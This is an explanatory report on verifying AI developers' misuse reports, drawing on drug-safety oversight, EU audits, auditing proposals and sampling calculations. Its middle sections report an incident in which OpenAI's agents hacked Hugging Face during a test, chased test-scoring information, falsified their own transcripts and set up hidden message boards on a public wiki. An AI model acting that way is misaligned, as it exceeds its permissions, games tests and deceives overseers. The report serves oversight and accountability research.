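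The part of the AI Act on general-purpose models doesn't give the AI Office the right to enter a developer's offices, as a drug inspector can enter a drug company's. The Office has stronger powers, including on-site inspection, over some products that a developer builds on its own model, but these are for enforcing the Act's rules on AI systems. Testing a model reveals little about misuse reporting. A test might show that the model will write malware, but not how many users asked for malware last year or what the company did about them.

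### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The closest thing to a regular inspection will come from the EU's Digital Services Act, which was written mainly for social networks, online shops and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the part of the Act that covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must now prepare for yearly independent audits and data requests from researchers.

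OpenAI chooses and pays the auditor, much as companies do for their financial accounts. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the law bars firms that have sold related non-audit services to OpenAI in the previous 12 months, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. OpenAI must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. If the auditor's verdict isn't fully positive, OpenAI has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or justify not following them.

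The audit tests whether the service complies with the Act, so it would cover some of the questions that matter for misuse reporting and leave out others:

| Question | Would the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Has OpenAI properly assessed how ChatGPT could spread illegal content or endanger elections, public health or children? | Yes |
| Are its measures against those risks reasonable and effective? | Yes |
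| Are the moderation figures in its EU transparency reports correct? | Yes |
| Does it promptly tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life? | Yes, if ChatGPT counts as a hosting service under the Act |
| Are its published threat reports accurate, and which cases did it leave out? | Not directly, because the Act doesn't require these reports |
| How do people misuse OpenAI's models through other companies' software? | Probably not, because the designation is for ChatGPT |
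| How do people misuse Claude or other developers' models? | No |

The check on moderation figures could be especially useful. An auditor could compare OpenAI's records of its decisions with the European enforcement totals it publishes, though this would cover only the misuse that OpenAI had noticed.

The question about threats to life could matter even more. The Act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to inform the authorities promptly when they become aware of a suspected crime involving a threat to life. It is uncertain how this requirement applies to private chatbot conversations. If it does apply, OpenAI would have a duty in Europe that it didn't clearly have in Canada, and an auditor could check whether it had complied.

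The public may not see an audit report until early 2028. OpenAI's extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, which means around the end of 2026. The first audit is due within a year of that. OpenAI then has up to three months to publish the report and may remove confidential information from it.

Researchers might learn things that auditors don't look for. Approved researchers can request internal data to study major risks to people in the EU. They apply through a national regulator, which for OpenAI would be Ireland's. They could, for instance, ask for data to estimate how much misuse OpenAI misses. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it could reasonably argue for protecting details of how its classifiers catch criminals. Users' conversations also contain personal information, so researchers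 might get statistics instead of the original messages.

### Enforcement so far

The EU has already enforced some of these rules. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. X shares an owner with the AI developer xAI, but the fine was for how X ran its social network.

The sexualised images that people made with xAI's Grok prompted more direct action. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before offering Grok's features in the EU, and California's attorney general opened a separate one into xAI. Both inquiries were mainly about whether the companies had done enough to prevent the misuse, which anyone using X could already see.

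California's largest case against an AI developer also concerns prevention. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The central allegation, according to the Los Angeles Times, is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. It concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models, not whether the company told the authorities or the public what had happened. The models also misbehaved on their own, so even a victory for California might establish little about the reporting of human misuse.

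British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting deals more directly with a failure to report, but the province is suing as an injured party, not as a regulator enforcing a reporting rule. No AI developer appears to have paid a penalty anywhere for failing to report misuse it had found.

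## Evidence that does not pass through the maker

Even the most thorough inspection of a drug company starts from records that the company kept. Hospitals, insurers and courts hold other evidence of the same harms, and regulators can use it to find what the company missed or left out. Outsiders hold far less evidence of AI misuse. In the fullest outside check of a developer's internal records so far, OpenAI gave three researchers access for six days, and they were studying misbehaviour by its models rather than misuse by users.

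### Searching health records for drug harms

The simplest independent source is a doctor or patient who writes straight to the regulator, through the FDA's MedWatch programme or Britain's Yellow Card scheme. The manufacturer can't delay such a report or class it as minor, and the regulator can ask the sender for missing details. In Canada and Britain, these reports tend to be more complete than the ones companies send. Reporting still depends on someone suspecting that the drug caused the harm.

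Health records don't depend on suspicion. When a patient has a heart attack, the hospital records it and the insurer pays for it, whether or not anyone blames a drug, and pharmacy records show what the patient was taking. The FDA began building its Sentinel system in 2008 to search records like these. By 2016 it covered 178 million members of health plans, according to Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

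Sentinel doesn't collect the records in one place. Instead, the FDA sends its question to the organisations that hold them:

1. FDA staff choose a question, such as whether people who start one blood thinner bleed more often than people who start another.
2. A coordinating centre turns the question into a computer program.
3. Each insurer or health system runs the program on its own computers, on data it has already put into a shared format.
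4. It sends back counts and other summary results, while the patients' records stay where they are.
5. The centre combines the results.

Because the records include everyone who took the drug, the FDA can calculate how often a harm occurs, which it can't do from reports alone.

Katherine Yih and colleagues used Sentinel's vaccine programme to measure a rare risk of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq. They examined more than 500,000 first doses and estimated that the first dose caused about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, per 100,000 infants. The margin of error was wide, from 0.2 to 3.2. The manufacturer's main trial had vaccinated about 35,000 infants, and at that rate about half an extra case would be expected among them. The FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label in 2013, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the study in 2014.

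Sentinel did less well with the asthma drug montelukast. Patients and doctors had reported depression, aggression and suicides among people who took it. A Sentinel study compared montelukast users with people who used inhaled steroids and found no increase in treated depression or self-harm. In March 2020 the FDA still gave the drug its strongest type of warning, partly because of the individual reports. Insurance records include nightmares and mood changes only if the patient sees a doctor who writes them down, so individual reports may be better evidence of this kind of harm than millions of insurance claims.

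Patadia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that Europe had run several such projects but had no lasting system. The European Medicines Agency set one up, called DARWIN EU, in 2022, with a coordinating centre at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. It works much like Sentinel. Many of its studies measure how doctors use a drug rather than look for new harms. One of the first examined prescriptions for valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm unborn children. European regulators can use results like these to check, without asking the manufacturer, whether a safety warning has changed what doctors do.

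### How the danger of Vioxx came out

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. Evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks existed in several places, and some of that evidence existed years before anyone outside Merck saw it or looked for it.

| Evidence | When it existed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Merck's VIGOR trial: more heart attacks on Vioxx than on another painkiller, naproxen | 2000 | 2000 |
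| Health records from four European countries: more heart attacks while patients took Vioxx | From 2000 | 2018, when researchers published a search of them |
| Merck's internal analysis of two trials in patients with dementia or memory problems: about three times the death rate on placebo | April 2001 | 2008, from documents released in lawsuits |
| Records of the US health provider Kaiser Permanente: more heart attacks at high doses | By August 2004 | August 2004 |
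| Merck's APPROVe trial: more heart attacks and strokes than on placebo | September 2004 | September 2004 |
| Reports in the World Health Organization's database: an unusually large share of heart attacks | Mostly about heart attacks before September 2004 | Late 2004 onwards |

The VIGOR trial compared Vioxx with naproxen, another painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs. About 0.5 per cent of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers suggested that naproxen was protective.

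The FDA had the VIGOR results by June 2000. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes two reports that the agency prepared in February 2001 on possible heart problems that people had reported with Vioxx. But the FDA didn't require the further safety trials that outside scientists were calling for. A warning appeared on the label in April 2002.

In a 2008 *JAMA* paper, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used lawsuit documents to reconstruct more worrying evidence from Merck's files. In April 2001 the company had combined two trials testing whether Vioxx could slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease, and counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. Three months later it gave the FDA a different count, 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, which left out patients who had died well after they stopped taking the drug. Both counts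 can be correct, but the second makes the drug look much safer. Merck rejected the criticism of how it had reported the deaths.

Lawsuits also revealed how papers on Merck's trials were written. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critical article on industry ghostwriting, describes a journal paper that omitted some of the patients' deaths in another Vioxx trial. That paper's first author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft, and then asked him to edit it. A regulator's inspectors might never have asked who wrote a journal article. But lawsuits produce documents only after people have been hurt and have sued, and lawyers ask for what will help their clients, so the documents come late and are a biased selection.

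The health records contained evidence much earlier. Patadia and colleagues searched databases covering about 30 million people in the Netherlands, Denmark, Britain and Italy. By the third quarter of 2000, heart attacks were about 4.5 times as common while patients were taking Vioxx as when they weren't. The ratio later settled at around 2. The researchers warn that their method didn't correct for other differences between the groups, which might explain some or all of the increase.

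The same researchers found no signal in the World Health Organization's database of reports until the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn Vioxx. Of the 2,422 reports they eventually counted, 93 per cent concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Doctors and patients apparently connected these heart attacks to the drug after hearing the news. The study may exaggerate the delay, because its listed search terms include acute and silent heart attacks but not the plain term "myocardial infarction", under which earlier reports could have been filed.

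A second study, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), used British family doctors' records to examine 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. One method compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, and detected the danger within two years of the launch. Another compared these patients with similar patients who had no such event. It took three years, and put the increase in risk over the whole period at only 18 per cent. The faster method may overstate the risk of a new drug, because when a drug is becoming more popular, patients are more likely to be taking it in the later period even if it does no harm.

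Both studies looked for a danger that the researchers already knew about, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have had thousands of combinations of drug and disease to choose from. But VIGOR had already given the FDA a reason to check this one. If Sentinel had existed, the agency could have compared new users of Vioxx with users of several other painkillers to test whether naproxen was protective. Instead, Vioxx stayed on sale until another of Merck's own trials showed the risk.

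### What outsiders can see of AI misuse

No AI equivalent of Sentinel exists, because nobody outside the developer routinely records both the use of a model and the harm that followed. Outsiders have to work from pieces of evidence:

| Source | What it can see without the developer's logs | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | A break-in, a fake message or missing money | Whether the attacker used AI, and whose |
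| Police | Chats saved on a suspect's phone or computer, bank records, witnesses | Users they have no reason to investigate |
| Security companies | Attacks on their customers, malicious software, servers left open | How much of the work the AI did, unless the attackers left their prompts behind |
| Other developers | The part of an operation that used their own models | The rest of it |
| Public incident databases | Whatever journalists, researchers and developers have published | Cases that nobody has published |
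| Whistleblowers | Arguments and decisions inside the company | What other teams know |

A victim can detect an attack without knowing who is behind it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had attacked the company without instruction from a human criminal, but Hugging Face couldn't have known that. It detected the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent, but didn't know whose until OpenAI told it, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. By then it had already contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

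OpenAI took even longer to recognise its own part. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruders had reached its data. On July 20 it found evidence that its own agents were responsible (dates from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face knew of the attack before OpenAI did, but only OpenAI could say who was behind it. When a criminal misuses a model, the victim may never hear from the developer.

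Police sometimes recover a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. In January 2025, police in Las Vegas said that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Such evidence can show that a developer missed a case or kept quiet about one. But police normally find it after a crime, and may keep it private until a trial. If they get the chats from the developer with a warrant, the evidence still depends on the developer's records.

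Security companies and government cyber agencies can occasionally identify the AI model used in an attack without help from its developer. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands. The prompts were inside the software, so analysts could read them. But most attackers who use AI do so before the attack, to plan it or write the code, and the finished program may show no sign of that.

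Other developers could supply some of the missing evidence, since criminals often use several models. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that they had agreed to share information about threats. They share it privately, so the public cannot use it to check a developer's threat report.

Anyone can read public incident databases, but they mostly repeat what others have already published, as MITRE's entry on the GTG-1002 campaign does. They are more useful for cases that came to light through a victim, a court or the police, which a reader could look for in the developers' reports.

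Whistleblowers can reveal things that the developer's logs don't contain. The logs of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account contained her messages, but not the argument among OpenAI's staff over whether to call the police. Speaking out can be risky. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. That June, in a public letter covered by PBS's *Current, former OpenAI employees warn company not doing enough*, current and former staff asked AI companies for stronger protection. An insider's account needs checking, because one employee may know only part of the story or have a grievance.

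### How three researchers tested OpenAI's records

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two outside groups to study its agents' behaviour. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, sent two people, and Redwood Research, a research group that works on keeping AI systems under control, sent one. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the three researchers could see and how they checked it. Although the case involved no human misuse, they faced the same problem as anyone trying to verify a threat report, because they had to decide whether the records OpenAI gave them were complete.

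OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, and the researchers couldn't tell what the search had missed. But they also had a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another, which they could compare with the transcripts.

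On their second visit they picked 100 of the messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

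Before this result, the researchers had proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI had chosen to go ahead without it because assembling it would take too long. After the researchers' draft warned that most of the activity might be missing, OpenAI collected a larger set and invited them back. This time, with about 1,300 transcripts, they took a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and another six to an agent that had probably written them.

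The test is a small reconciliation audit, similar to comparing call-centre notes with a regulator's database. It revealed a serious gap that the researchers could not have seen by reading the transcripts they had. To do the same for misuse, an auditor would need two records that the developer keeps for different purposes, such as its list of banned accounts and its staff's internal messages about dangerous users.

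The extra data also changed the findings. On the third visit, the researchers discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, all from small tests, and couldn't rule out having missed subtler cases. An auditor of misuse would have less reason to worry about falsified records, since a fraudster who uses ChatGPT can't normally edit OpenAI's logs.

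The researchers and OpenAI published separate reports on August 26. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers the whole incident, including the company's response, and states that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt its staff had given the agents. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and other evidence from its systems.

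METR and Redwood mainly added detail about what the agents did and why. They counted about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which roughly 700 joined the attack. They also corrected a common explanation, reported by The Decoder from Hugging Face's forensic analysis, that the agents aimed to steal the answers to a test. Of the 100 agents they analysed that joined at the busiest time, about 60 seemed to be mainly after information on how the test was scored, and about 30 after answers or other agents' work. Hugging Face could see what the intruders did on its servers, but the evidence of their reasons was in OpenAI's records.

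These counts are approximate, because three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and its summaries tended to be too charitable about the agents' behaviour. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

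### Who set the terms

OpenAI planned a two-day visit at the end of July and extended it twice in August, to six days in total. It limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, and almost all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The researchers could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned repairs, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

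The investigators also couldn't run the research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had shut the model down and that its own researchers had no access either. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it needed to get through the data. This financial tie is weaker than a consultant's contract, though the investigation still ran on the company's tools and at the speed the company allowed.

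OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers kept one safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text. They wrote that it had not. If it had, readers would have known from the statement that something was missing, but not what.

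Any investigator who needs a company's permission to come back will feel a subtler pressure that is harder to deal with. METR acknowledges that a tough report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and the admission is to its credit.

Critics thought OpenAI had kept too much control. Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days, why OpenAI had confined them to the attack on Hugging Face, and why they had no access to the main model. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disputed that trade secrets justify such limits. She told the *New York Times*, in remarks quoted by the AI Now Institute, that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also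 have intellectual property to protect.

The researchers were more positive, describing OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and the exercise as an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had no obligation to give them access, and it supplied the data that exposed the gap in its first selection. But the researchers needed OpenAI's agreement to change the focus of the exercise, whereas a British drug inspector who finds something unexpected can change the focus of an inspection on the spot.

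The limits on scope soon mattered. OpenAI employees had told the researchers that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On September 4, nine days after the two reports came out, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki for programmers as one. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, had found more than 15,000 edits just by searching the open web, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had known for weeks but said nothing publicly. It confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

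People with no access had therefore revealed a case that the invited investigators had no mandate to look for. They could do this because the agents had written on a public website. The same kind of search might uncover fake news sites or networks of fake accounts, but not malware that someone wrote in a private chat.

### Access to more than one developer

METR had tried a broader review earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it unpublished information, including how they used the models themselves (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). METR concluded that such agents could plausibly have started a small operation of their own without anyone knowing. None of the four companies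 had an obvious commercial reason to want that finding published.

According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each could still decide which of its non-public evidence METR might publish. The published report carries the same kind of redaction statement as the later one on Hugging Face. An advantage of reviewing four companies at once is that if three let an investigator publish something, the fourth will find it harder to defend a refusal as normal practice.

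OpenAI has since moved towards longer visits. On November 16 it announced that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would become "embedded assessors" of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of that (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

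By early December Apollo, one of the four, was complaining too. It said that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it (EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026)). Apollo was at least free to say so while the work was still under way.

All these reviews concern how models behave. No outside group appears to have had similar access to check a developer's threat reports. A developer would have a better reason to refuse that access, because the files behind a threat report contain customers' private conversations, including those of some customers the developer wrongly suspected. The Hugging Face transcripts, by contrast, recorded the work of OpenAI's own agents.

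## Ways to verify AI misuse reports independently

METR and Redwood could check OpenAI's records only because OpenAI invited them, and only for as long as it allowed. Researchers, industry groups and legislators have proposed more permanent arrangements. Most of their proposals are about whether AI models are safe, but five designs could also help verify misuse reports: a government reporting system, accredited auditors, a standing team of investigators, shared searches of developers' logs, and protected channels for victims, researchers and staff. Each helps answer some of a reader's four questions: whether the published cases are accurate, whether serious cases are missing, what the totals mean, and whether the developer warned the authorities in time.

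### A government reporting system

Gailmard and colleagues propose a public system that combines compulsory and voluntary reports. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that endanger safety. Users, and businesses that build products on the models, could report less serious harms. A central office would send each report to the agency with expertise in the subject, such as the FDA for medical devices. Researchers could study the records with identifying details removed.

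The compulsory list is short because a broad duty could bring the agency so many minor reports that the serious ones would be harder to find. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes the same argument for the industry. It adds that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, so nobody could compare their reports. The forum's members have an interest in a short list because they would have to file these reports, but Amazon's million false alarms show that the problem is real.

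Drug regulators accept large numbers of reports and use statistical tests to sort them. These tests need many reports in a standard format, which AI misuse reporting doesn't have, so it makes sense to start with a short list of reportable incidents. But a list limited to catastrophes, like California's, leaves out nearly every case in a threat report. Gailmard and colleagues therefore propose that regulators review the list regularly. California legislators expanded the state's data breach law this way, adding types of data, such as biometric identifiers, that they had not previously treated as high-risk.

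Companies also worry that their reports will become evidence against them. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 existing reporting systems, most of them American, and found that the level of protection varied widely. It is strongest in aviation, where pilots who report safety problems through a NASA scheme are shielded from civil liability and immune from penalties such as losing their licence. For AI, they suggest that a company that reports promptly and openly should not face punitive enforcement unless it was wilfully negligent or guilty of misconduct.

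Shielding developers too much from liability would give them less reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of proposed US rules, argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, would give a developer's other duties consequences. As a compromise, drug law doesn't treat a manufacturer's report as an admission of fault but still lets patients sue over the harm. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have told the police about the Tumbler Ridge account without admitting fault, and the victims' families could still have sued.

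Governments may lack the staff to use the reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024, while Anthropic raised $4 billion from Amazon alone. Stanford HAI replies that a reporting system doesn't need a huge new agency and can grow in stages. That may be true of collecting reports, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring reports doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. Drug regulators partly solve this by charging the companies they regulate. The FDA gets much of its drug-review budget from manufacturers' fees, which critics say makes it too dependent on the industry.

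A government system would help most with timeliness, because an official record would show when each report arrived. It would also reveal some severe cases that developers had left out of their publications. But nobody would compare the reports with the developers' own files, so a developer could still omit a case or fail to recognise one. As Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge, incident reports can't show how common a harm is unless developers also disclose how much people use their models.

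### Accredited auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent organisations examine developers' confidential records and publish their conclusions. The auditors would check what each company claims about its safety and security, including its defences against misuse. Because audits can be shallow or deep, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

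| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The model, a few internal documents and the company's written statements | Differences between the documents and what staff do; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, samples of training and testing logs, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; a long-running cover-up |
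| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or internal message about safety, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, with tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections and more than one audit team | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

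The researchers recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and, before long, level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They count among the first level 1 audits METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

A level 1 audit would add little to a threat report, because the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2, the auditor could open the file behind a published case. For the GTG-1002 campaign, the auditor might check how Anthropic calculated Claude's share of the work and how many organisations the hackers got into. The auditor could also run a reconciliation audit of the accounts that had worried the developer's reviewers. The levels mainly cover model tests and release decisions, so an audit of misuse reporting would also need samples of customer logs and account files.

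Developers have good reason to guard those files, because a criminal who learned how the classifiers work could evade them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored computers, under confidentiality agreements. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public would get a summary. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions.

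Drug inspectors also see trade secrets, and the MHRA redacts its reports before releasing them. But publishing how AI misuse is detected can help people evade detection, and drug regulators have no experience of that danger, since publishing how they detect liver damage doesn't make it harder to detect. For AI, only the auditor, the company and the regulator will be able to see some findings, and readers will have to trust the auditor instead of the developer.

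That trust is harder to justify if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company, require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent, but so few companies build frontier models that AI auditors might need a higher one. At level 3, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The researchers also want an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one Congress created for auditors of company accounts after the Enron scandal.

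Drug companies pay for inspections too, but the regulator decides when to inspect and whom to send. A government could do the same for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. At $1 million each, five level 2 audits would cost $5 million, half the AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget. Developers with billions in revenue could easily pay that through a fee.

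### What auditors can learn from logs

Suppose a developer's reviewers looked at 50,000 flagged cases last year and closed them without telling the authorities. An auditor picks 300 at random, reads each in full, and finds none that the developer should have reported. If the true share of such mistakes is *p*, then:

Chance of finding none = (1 − *p*)^300

For *p* = 1 per cent, the answer is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The auditor would therefore have been unlikely to get a clean sample if more than 1 per cent of the cases were mistakes, and can be about 95 per cent confident that the true share is lower. There is a shortcut for samples with no mistakes:

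Upper limit = 3 ÷ sample size = 3 ÷ 300 = 1 per cent

One per cent of 50,000 is 500, so even if the auditor found no wrongly unreported cases in the sample, there could still be several hundred among the 50,000. To lower the limit to 50, the auditor would need to find none in a sample of 3,000. At 20 minutes a case, that would take 1,000 hours of reading instead of 100.

An auditor could probably read all of the most dangerous cases, those in which OpenAI's reviewers wanted to call the police and managers refused, instead of a sample. OpenAI made only about 200 referrals to law enforcement in a recent quarter, so the list of refusals is probably short. It would include the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI banned in June 2025, if press reports of the staff's debate are right.

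Drug inspectors can rely on the law to decide which cases a company should have reported, but an auditor of an AI developer would mostly have to use the developer's own policy. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, the auditor might have agreed that the account did not meet the threshold for reporting. Such an audit can show that a company follows its policy and gives outsiders a chance to argue about whether the policy is right.

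Flagged cases also reveal nothing about misuse that the developer never noticed. To find that, auditors would have to sample ordinary conversations, where misuse is rare. If one conversation in 100,000 involves misuse, they need about 300,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one:

| What auditors sample | Assumed share they would recognise as misuse | Sample for a 95% chance of finding one | Reading time at two minutes each |
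|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |
| The same, if auditors recognise only half of the misuse | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 20,000 hours |
| Conversations that the classifiers almost flagged | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |

Finding one missed case would prove only that the developer misses some. To estimate the total to within about 20 per cent, auditors would need to find around 100 cases, which means reading ten million conversations. They could concentrate on conversations that the classifiers almost flagged, but would then overlook misuse that looks completely innocent. Sampling whole accounts would also work better than sampling single conversations, because a criminal can split a fraud into requests that each look harmless.

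In practice, auditors would have to have an AI model do most of the reading, as METR and Redwood did, and have people reread a sample to measure the model's error rate. The sample should include conversations that the model judged harmless.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. The developer's staff have already read many of the flagged cases, so an auditor who reads them too adds fairly little intrusion, but a random sample of 300,000 conversations would expose many innocent people who had confided in a chatbot about their health, work or marriage. Drug regulators protect patients by replacing names with codes, but a long conversation can identify someone without a name, and drug regulation has no good solution to this. The least intrusive approach is for the auditors' software to search the conversations on the developer's computers and show the auditors only the few that look like serious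 misuse.

Auditors could avoid most of this reading by staging misuse themselves. They might open 100 accounts that imitate known scams, without telling the developer which accounts they are, and count how many it catches. If it caught 60, its detection rate for that kind of scam would probably be between 50 and 70 per cent. Detection rates are the hardest figures to get from published totals. Drug regulators can't run a similar test, because nobody may injure a patient to see whether the doctor reports it. However, auditors can imitate only methods they know, and real criminals may be better at hiding.

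### Investigating the worst failures

Unlike an audit, which samples many cases, an investigation explains a single incident. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that developers keep a log of serious incidents involving their AI agents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

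The proposal is about models that misbehave. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To investigate human misuse, investigators would need less access to training data and more access to account records and internal messages. After an attack, they would ask when the company first flagged the user, who reviewed the account, what the reviewers recommended, and why the company did or didn't tell the police.

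Such a team could also search Anthropic's enforcement records for accounts belonging to the four hacking groups that CrowdStrike found. That search alone would show whether Anthropic missed the groups, or banned them and left them out of its report.

The weakness of investigating by invitation is that the company can set the terms, as OpenAI did when it set the dates and scope of METR's investigation. A permanent public body could have the legal power to choose its own cases and demand records. The US National Transportation Safety Board works this way for plane crashes. It can't fine anyone and is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, and the law bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These limits give companies less reason to resist its conclusions, although victims can still gather their own evidence.

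Drug regulation has no real equivalent of an independent investigator. The agencies that approve drugs also investigate what goes wrong with them, so they may have to examine their own mistakes.

The Frontier Model Forum objects to deadlines that assume a company has already worked out the cause of an incident, because they produce hasty and unreliable reports. The drug rules avoid this with follow-up reports, and an investigating body could likewise publish a short statement of facts first and its explanation later.

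Investigations would provide the most detailed and best-tested accounts of individual cases. They wouldn't help much in estimating the total number of cases, because investigators would pick the most serious events. Investigators might also never hear of a case that a developer hadn't disclosed, unless a victim or an employee told them.

### One question for every developer

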